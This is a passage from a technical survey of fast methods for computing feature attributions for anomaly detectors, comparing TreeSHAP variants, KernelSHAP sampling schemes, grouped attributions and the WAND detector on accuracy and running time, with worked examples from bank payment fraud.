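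*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) reports more recent measurements on much larger data. Nadel and Wettenstein trained a model of 100 shallow trees on each of two well-known data sets, one of card payments and one of network traffic, then computed Shapley values with background filling for hundreds of thousands or millions of records. The times are for an ordinary processor, and those for the SHAP package are estimates because the full runs would have taken too long.

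| | Card payments | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 397 | 127 |
| Records explained | 472,432 | 2,984,154 |
| Background records | 118,108 | 4,898,431 |
| SHAP package (estimate) | 10 days | 8 years |
| PLTreeShap (2023) | 245 seconds | 44 minutes |
| WOODELF, their own method | 12 seconds | 162 seconds |

The SHAP package compares every explained record with every background record. The network data have about 260 times as many such pairs as the card data, and the estimated running time is about 290 times as long. PLTreeShap and WOODELF process the two sets one after the other, so their running time grows with the sum of the set sizes instead of the product. WOODELF can do this because many background records share the same pattern of following or leaving the path to a given leaf at each split. A tree with six levels has at most 64 such patterns per leaf, so WOODELF only needs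 to count the background records with each pattern.

These models were trained on labelled frauds and attacks, but the method requires only that a model be a sum of trees, so it should also work for the average number of splits in an isolation forest. It doesn't apply to autoencoders or nearest-neighbour detectors. Nadel and Wettenstein also warn that it may be slower than older methods on very deep trees or small data sets.

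The SHAP package reportedly uses only the first 100 rows of a larger background set, without warning the user, which could mislead a bank. If the bank's table is sorted by time, those rows might all be payments made just after midnight. The hour could then receive a large share of the attribution for an ordinary afternoon payment.

KernelSHAP's measured running time usually grows more slowly than the number of queries, because part of the work is the same for any sample size. In tests for *Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021), increasing the number of coalitions at least 27-fold, from 77 to the default of more than 2,048, multiplied the running time by only 4 to 11. The calculated times above are therefore better for comparing settings than for predicting exact running times.

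### Smaller samples, larger errors

The easiest way to save time is to sample fewer coalitions, but this makes the shares less accurate. For 50 features, the default sample of 2,148 coalitions is already too small to include all 2,450 coalitions that either contain exactly two features or leave out exactly two.

Sampling estimates each feature's share by averaging its contributions over a few random orders instead of all of them. Suppose the bank's payment has 47 more features that its detector ignores. With background filling, the amount adds 4 on average if it comes before the price level and 7 if it comes after, so its true share is 5.5 and an estimate from a single order is off by 1.5. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many queries. KernelSHAP fits a regression instead of averaging over orders, but its error shrinks at roughly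 the same rate.

The choice of background records adds a second error, which shrinks in the same way. Each order in the table uses 49 coalitions. The last column shows the typical error in the amount's share when both the orders and the background records are random.

| Orders | Background records | Queries | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 100 | 215,600 | 0.37 |
| 11 | 100 | 53,900 | 0.54 |
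| 4 | 100 | 19,600 | 0.81 |
| 44 | 10 | 21,560 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 10 | 1,960 | 1.2 |

Cutting the queries to a tenth more than doubles the error, whether the bank draws fewer orders or uses fewer background records. Increasing only one of the two has limited value, because with 100 background records the error stays near 0.29 however many orders the bank draws. Beyond some size, adding background records stops helping. Wang and colleagues raised their background from 500 to 2,000 records and found no significant change in how well SHAP matched the true relationships in their data.

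The acceptable error depends on how the attributions will be used. The true shares of the amount and the price level are 5.5 and 2.5, so even a rough estimate will usually put the amount first. But if two other features had shares of 0.3 and 0.2, an error of 0.37 would make their order close to random. An analyst who reads only the top feature can use a much smaller sample than an engineer who needs the whole ranking.

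A method can also choose coalitions by a fixed rule instead of at random. *Shaping Up SHAP* (2023) describes one that can stop after the first "layer", the coalitions that contain only one feature or leave out only one. On a small table of Boston house prices, this took 0.003 seconds per explanation for one model, compared with 0.083 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 coalitions and 0.22 for exact values. Because the rule is fixed, repeated runs give the same answer, including any error from the missing coalitions, so repeating the run can't reveal that error.

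Since SHAP version 0.47, KernelSHAP has also simplified the result by default. It selects ten features and gives the others a share of zero. This removes many small, unreliable shares. But if a server failure disturbs 47 measurements, as in SHAD, at least 37 of them will get no share unless the engineer changes the setting.

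## Cheaper attributions and what they give up

Some methods that need less computation still compute Shapley values, but use the detector's structure or choose coalitions more carefully. Others explain whole sensors instead of single measurements, or don't use Shapley values.

### Exact values for trees

TreeSHAP, which the SHAP library uses for tree models, gets exact Shapley values without trying every coalition. It works through each tree one leaf at a time. Suppose one tree in a detector adds 8 points to the score if the amount is above 1 and the price level is below 0. The tree splits on the amount first. Of the training payments, 20% have an amount above 1, and 25% of those come from cheap shops. If a coalition lacks a feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches of the split and weights them by these percentages. For the flagged payment, this gives:

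| Features in the coalition | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 × 0.25 × 8 = 0.4 |
| Amount | 0.25 × 8 = 2 |
| Price level | 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 |
| Both | 8 |

The Shapley formula then assigns 4.0 points to the amount and 3.6 to the price level. The hour gets nothing from this leaf because no split on the path to it uses the hour. A leaf at depth 6 involves at most six features, even if the table has 500.

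There is a second saving. Each value in the table is a product with one factor per feature, so TreeSHAP only needs the total value of all coalitions of each size. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Linear TreeShap*, write these totals as a polynomial:

8 × (0.2 + y) × (0.25 + y) = 0.4 + 3.6y + 8y²

For example, the coalitions with one feature have a total value of 3.6. To get the amount's share, we first divide out its factor, which leaves 2 + 8y. We then average 2 and 8 and multiply by 1 − 0.2, which gives 4.0 again.

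A leaf at depth D has up to D factors to divide out, and each division changes up to D totals, so the work per leaf grows with D². The running time is therefore O(TLD²), meaning that it grows no faster than in proportion to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in any tree and D the greatest depth. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares this with O(TL2^M) for trying every coalition of M features. In its test, explaining one prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, took 0.08 seconds. The much slower TreeExplainer timings in the previous section came from trees with up to 20 levels.

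#### Faster versions

Later work mainly tries to reduce the D² factor in the running time. *Fast TreeSHAP* (Yang, 2021) made the method 1.5 times faster with the same memory and 2.5 times faster with slightly more. Linear TreeShap needs time proportional to D instead of D², but it suffers from rounding errors, according to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026).

Their own version adds every other feature to the coalition with probability p. In the example, the amount then contributes 0.8 × (2 + 6p) on average, and its Shapley value is the average of this expression over all p from 0 to 1, which is 4.0. For deeper trees the expression is a longer polynomial, but evaluating it at eight fixed values of p was accurate enough in all their tests. On 12 models, the method was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor, with a median of 3.84. The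 largest gain came from 1,000 trees with up to 52 levels, where explaining 1,000 records took 0.78 seconds instead of 8.3. The new method also avoids the serious rounding errors that TreeSHAP develops beyond 32 levels. XGBoost, a popular library for tree models, has adopted the new method. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports a version for graphics processors that was faster still in 17 of 18 tests.

These gains matter less for isolation forests. With common settings, a forest has 100 trees, each with at most 256 leaves and eight levels, so TLD² is only about 1.6 million simple steps.

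#### The order of the splits

The usual form of TreeSHAP has a weakness that none of these speed-ups remove. Suppose another tree uses the same rule but checks the price level first. Half of the training payments come from cheap shops, and 10% of those have a large amount. This is consistent with the earlier percentages, since 5% of all payments meet both conditions either way. The two trees give every payment the same score, but the shares change:

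| Method | Amount | Price level |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, tree splits on amount first | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| TreeSHAP, tree splits on price level first | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Background filling, either tree | 5.0 | 2.6 |

Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the method can explain equivalent trees differently, and they say people use it anyway because it is efficient. Background filling avoids the problem but takes longer. WOODELF, the fast method by Nadel and Wettenstein, makes background filling practical for shallow trees, but part of its work triples with each additional level, growing by a factor of 729 at six levels and about 3.5 billion at 20. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) adapts WOODELF to deeper trees.

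### Better samples of coalitions

Autoencoders and nearest-neighbour detectors have no tree structure to speed up the calculation, so their users have to sample coalitions of features. KernelSHAP samples very small and very large coalitions most often. With 50 features, and ignoring refinements in the software, 23% of the coalitions it draws contain exactly one feature or leave out exactly one, while 0.9% contain exactly 25.

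*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) shows that this preference is a rule of thumb and derives a better one. Its method, Leverage SHAP, treats each coalition as a row in KernelSHAP's regression and samples rows in proportion to their leverage, a standard measure of how much a row can affect the fit. Leverage depends only on the coalition's size, and every size gets the same total probability, so the method picks a size from 1 to 49 at random, then a random coalition of that size. Leverage SHAP's average error was about half that of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP with the same number of coalitions.

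Musco and Witter also prove that the number of coalitions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features. With that many, the regression is guaranteed to fit almost as well as it would with all coalitions. This guarantee is less useful for the bank's payment, because even the best fit was off by 2 points for four of the six coalitions. The method also doesn't reduce the number of background records needed.

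#### Why pairs help

A simpler trick is to draw each coalition together with its complement, which contains all the other features. Researchers had long known that this helps, and *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) explains why.

The payment shows the effect. For the amount alone, KernelSHAP's regression predicts 6 but the detector gives 4. For the complement, price level and hour, it predicts 4 but the detector gives 2. Both predictions are 2 points too high, so the difference between them is correct:

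4 − 2 = 6 − 3 − 1

The left side contains the detector's values, and the right side contains the true shares of the amount, price level and hour. Every pair of coalitions gives an exact equation like this if the score is a sum of terms that each involve one or two features. For such a score with 50 features, 49 suitable pairs would be enough to calculate the exact shares, which means evaluating 98 coalitions instead of the default 2,148.

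Real detectors also respond to combinations of three or more features, for which the errors no longer cancel. Including these combinations in PolySHAP's regression made the estimates more accurate in the researchers' tests. But 50 features form 19,600 groups of three, and the regression needs more coalitions than unknowns, so a user with a few thousand coalitions has to select which groups to include.

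Fumagalli and colleagues also describe methods that fit a tree model to the sampled coalitions and read the Shapley values from that model. One of these, ProxySPEX, beat KernelSHAP when the sample was smaller than five times the number of features, and about matched it with larger samples. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the idea of balancing coalition sizes to a different way of estimating Shapley values. Some of these improvements are easy to combine. For example, Leverage SHAP can also draw its coalitions in pairs.

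### Networks that predict the shares

FastSHAP, a 2022 method by Jethani and colleagues, does most of its computation in advance. It trains a neural network that takes a record and returns estimates of all its Shapley values at once. Training doesn't require exact Shapley values. Instead, the software adds up the network's estimates for a random coalition of features in a training record and compares the sum with the coalition's actual value. It then adjusts the network to reduce the error, which FastSHAP weights as KernelSHAP does. Musco and Witter describe methods of this kind as using information from one record to explain another with less computation.

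FastSHAP suits a bank that has to explain thousands of alarms from the same detector. But its network is trained mostly on normal payments, while the bank wants explanations of abnormal ones, so the network's estimates may be worst for a new kind of fraud. An analyst who distrusts a KernelSHAP result can draw more coalitions, but running FastSHAP again gives the same answer. The bank also has to retrain the network whenever it changes the detector or the background.

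### Explaining groups

A time-series detector may have thousands of inputs, but an engineer usually wants to know which sensor to check. ShaTS therefore computes Shapley values for groups of inputs. It either keeps all of a group's observed values or replaces them all with values from a background window. The user can group inputs by time step, sensor or part of the plant.

*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) tested this on recordings of attacks on a small water treatment plant built for security research. The detector was a neural network that read ten-second windows with 69 inputs per second, for a total of 690. The inputs came from 44 sensors, pumps and valves across six stages of treatment. With one group per stage, there are only 64 coalitions, so computing exact Shapley values would be feasible.

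For comparison, they ran KernelSHAP on all 690 inputs and added up the shares for each device or stage. The table covers the 21 attacks the detector found.

| Ranked first | ShaTS | KernelSHAP, shares added up |
|---|---|---|
| An attacked device | 14 of 21 | 6 of 21 |
| An attacked stage | 19 of 21 | 8 of 21 |

In one attack on a single sensor, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the total attribution, while KernelSHAP gave it 17.8%. KernelSHAP estimated 690 shares from 3,428 coalitions, about five per share, and adding up the shares also adds up their errors. A better sample of coalitions might have narrowed the gap.

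The plant records new measurements every second, so an explanation that takes longer than a second falls behind. Franco de la Peña and colleagues varied the window from 2 to 60 seconds, using 2,000 coalitions and 40 background windows. ShaTS's running time stayed nearly constant because it always computed 44 shares. KernelSHAP's inputs rose from 138 to 4,140 as the window grew, and its running time soon exceeded one second. In a separate test with ten-second windows, 8,000 coalitions and 320 background windows, KernelSHAP ran out of memory.

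Grouping accounts for only part of the speedup, because KernelSHAP did its Shapley calculations on the CPU even when the detector ran on the GPU. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), which tests another grouping method, suggests that grouping itself adds computing time. With 50 queries each, KernelSHAP took 0.026 seconds per record, while four methods designed for time series took between 0.47 and 2.0 seconds. Grouping therefore saves time only if it reduces the number of queries needed.

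Grouping also hides what happens within a group. An engineer who groups by sensor learns which sensor to check but not which second of the window mattered. The ShaTS results also call for caution because the detector had learned from labelled attacks and 12.1% of the background windows contained attacks. When ShaTS "removed" a sensor, it sometimes replaced the sensor's readings with those from another attack.

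### Attributions without Shapley values

Many detectors already calculate something for each feature, which can serve as an attribution at almost no cost.

**Reconstruction error.** The linear autoencoder from the first section always split its error equally between amount and price level. The method works better when more features measure the same thing. If k features normally agree, one of them is wrong, and the autoencoder replaces all of them with their average, the faulty feature gets (k − 1)/k of the total error, which is 50% for two features, 67% for three and 90% for ten. The method cannot explain an anomaly that the autoencoder rebuilds well, such as the contamination in the bottle. On the SHAD benchmark, attributions that split a detector's score in this way did no better than a random order.

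**Gradients.** For the flagged payment, the gradient of the bank's score is 6 for the amount, −6 for the price level and 2 for the hour. Multiplying each by the feature's distance from the average gives 12, 6 and 2, which ranks the features in the same order as the Shapley values. This is the gradient × input method, which did well in Tritscher and colleagues' comparison. A neural network's whole gradient can be computed in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a few queries. But gradients only describe how the score changes close to the record. If the score levels off for extreme payments, their gradients are close to zero, and the most obvious anomalies get the least informative explanations. An isolation forest's score changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

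ECOD, a detector from 2022, estimates a tail probability for each feature separately, which is the fraction of training records at least as extreme. In a simplified version, the anomaly score is the sum of the negative logarithms of these fractions, so each feature's share can be read directly from the sum. The flagged payment gets 3.8 for its amount and 1.8 each for its price level and hour, for a total of 7.5 (the shares are rounded). An equally large payment at an expensive shop (a = 2, p = 2, h = 1) scores higher, at 9.4, although its amount fits the shop perfectly. ECOD explains single extreme values clearly but cannot detect an unusual combination of values.

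**DIFFI** explains isolation forests. For a single record, it follows the path through each tree and gives the features on that path more credit if the path is short. It then divides each feature's total credit by the number of times the feature appeared, so that a feature doesn't gain from being picked often. If a record is anomalous only because it combines ordinary values in an unusual way, isolating it usually takes several splits, so the credit is small and spreads to any other features on the path.

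**ExIFFI** works with a variant of isolation forest that cuts the data diagonally, using several features at once. It credits each cut with the size of the record's group before the cut divided by its size after. A cut that takes the record from a group of 256 to a group of four gets 256/4 = 64, while a cut that halves the group gets 2. ExIFFI divides this credit among the features according to their weight in the cut. Diagonal cuts can separate the bank's payment from normal ones, but a random cut through 50 features may involve all 50, including many unrelated to the anomaly.

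### WAND: directions as explanations

*Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026) describes WAND, a detector from September 2026 that looks for combinations of features and bases its explanations on them. WAND projects the data onto 1,024 random directions, each a weighted sum of the features, such as 0.71 × amount − 0.71 × price level. For each direction, it measures how far a record lies from the median in median absolute deviations (MADs). One MAD is the typical distance from the median, and half of the records lie closer than that.

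The record gets points only for the distance beyond a baseline, which depends on the number of records n:

baseline = √(2 ln n) + ln 2 / √(2 ln n)

For 1,000 payments, the baseline is 3.90 MADs. The flagged payment's amount is 2.97 MADs from the median, and its price level and hour are each 1.48 MADs from theirs, so none exceeds the baseline. In the direction above, the payment is 4.45 MADs from the median, 0.55 beyond the baseline. Diop calls this direction a witness.

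Some normal payments also exceed the baseline, about 9 in 1,000 in any one direction if they follow a bell curve. WAND therefore gives weight only to directions whose most extreme record lies further out than expected in artificial bell-curve data with the same correlations. It also looks for isolated records between clusters and checks each feature separately at a quarter of the weight.

The attribution uses the same numbers:

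share of feature j ∝ Σ (contribution of direction k to the score) × |weight of j in direction k| × |xⱼ − mⱼ|

The sum runs over the directions, xⱼ is the record's value for feature j, and mⱼ is that feature's median. If the sum included only the direction above, the amount would get 67% of the attribution, the price level 33% and the hour nothing. WAND can also compute attributions by multiplying the gradient of its score by each feature's distance from its median. The two methods usually rank the features similarly.

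In one example, Diop described bird photographs using 312 named attributes. The photographs showed sparrows and 15 birds from other families, such as pelicans and hummingbirds. WAND ranked those 15 as the most anomalous and gave bill length as the main reason for 14 of them.

WAND detects anomalies about as well as the best older methods. On the 47 ADBench data sets, its average ROC area was 0.777, compared with 0.762 for isolation forest, and its average rank was not significantly better.

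Diop also proves that enough random directions will expose every sufficiently clear anomaly, but the number needed grows very quickly as features are added. Suppose every direction within 30 degrees of the ideal one exposes an anomaly, and a user wants a 95% chance of exposing 100 anomalies. The formula then gives 61 directions for three features and nearly 10¹⁶ for 50. In practice, 1,024 directions worked well even on a data set with 1,555 features.

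#### The comparison

Diop compared WAND's explanations with others in two ways. In artificial data with 50 to 200 features, each anomaly deviated in three or six of them. These features either had unusual values or had values that looked nearly normal but broke the usual correlation. The two "planted" columns give the probability that a deviating feature ranked above a normal one.

The other test used 33 real data sets. It measured faithfulness as the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, with each record's original score set to 1. A random ranking scores about 0. The theoretical maximum is 1, but the best ranking for the bank's payment reaches only 0.33.

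| Attribution | Detector it explains | Planted, unusual values | Planted, broken correlation | Faithfulness | Extra queries | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAND, directions | WAND | 0.977 | 0.660 | 0.629 | 0 | 0.04 |
| WAND, gradient | WAND | 0.993 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0 | 0.05 |
| SHAP | WAND | 0.887 | 0.632 | 0.515 | 9,745 | 230 |
| LIME | WAND | 0.585 | 0.504 | 0.337 | 600 | 19 |
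| ECOD, built-in | ECOD | 0.968 | 0.635 | 0.290 | 0 | under 0.01 |
| Isolation forest, built-in | Isolation forest | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.031 | 0 | 5.9 |

At these speeds, explaining the 40,000 records of the denial-of-service attack in the previous section would take about 2.6 hours with SHAP and 1.6 seconds with WAND's directions. Explaining 1,000 alarms a day with SHAP would take less than four minutes daily, which most banks could accept.

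The difference in quality is less certain. SHAP and LIME were explaining WAND's own score, so the table doesn't show how well they explain other detectors. A bank that uses an autoencoder would have to switch to WAND to get WAND's explanations. SHAP also ran with only 9,745 queries, less than a twentieth of its default for 50 features and 100 background records.

The faithfulness test also favours WAND. The test removes a feature by replacing it with its median, and both of WAND's attributions multiply by the distance from that median. A feature at its median therefore gets no share from WAND, and removing it in the test changes nothing. This is the problem of shared references again, and Diop acknowledges not having tried other replacement values. Giving SHAP the medians as its reference would be fairer and would take much less computation, because each coalition would need only one query.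 WAND also led on the planted anomalies, which don't depend on replacement values, so its advantage is probably real but may be smaller than the scores of 0.63 and 0.52 suggest.

#### Why the isolation forest scored at chance

The isolation forest's built-in attribution did no better than guessing. Diop concludes that an explanation isn't necessarily faithful just because it comes from inside a good detector. That is right, but this attribution could hardly have done better. It follows the record's path through each tree and credits the feature used at each split, giving more credit for splits near the top. An isolation forest chooses those features at random, so at every depth each feature is equally likely to get the credit. Over many trees, all features end up with about the same total, whatever is wrong with the record.

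DIFFI and ExIFFI avoid this because they assign credit based on how well the splits isolate points. Diop tested neither method, so the result is weak evidence of how well isolation forests can be explained.

#### Broken correlations

The isolation forest's attribution was at chance for both kinds of planted anomaly. All the other attributions did worse when the anomaly was a broken correlation; the score for WAND's directions fell from 0.977 to 0.660. With 100 features, six of them deviating, a score of 0.977 means about two normal features rank above a typical deviating one, and a score of 0.660 means about 32 do. At the lower score, an analyst reading from the top of the ranking would see mostly irrelevant features.

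WAND did detect these anomalies, with a ROC area of 0.91, while ECOD was close to chance at 0.53. But WAND often failed to identify the features responsible. One likely reason is the factor |xⱼ − mⱼ|. In a broken correlation, each value may be close to its median, and a normal feature that happens to be further from its median can easily get a larger share. If the bank's payment had an amount of 3 and a price level of 0, the mismatch would be just as large, but WAND would give the price level no share. Shapley values with the average payment as the reference would also give it no share.
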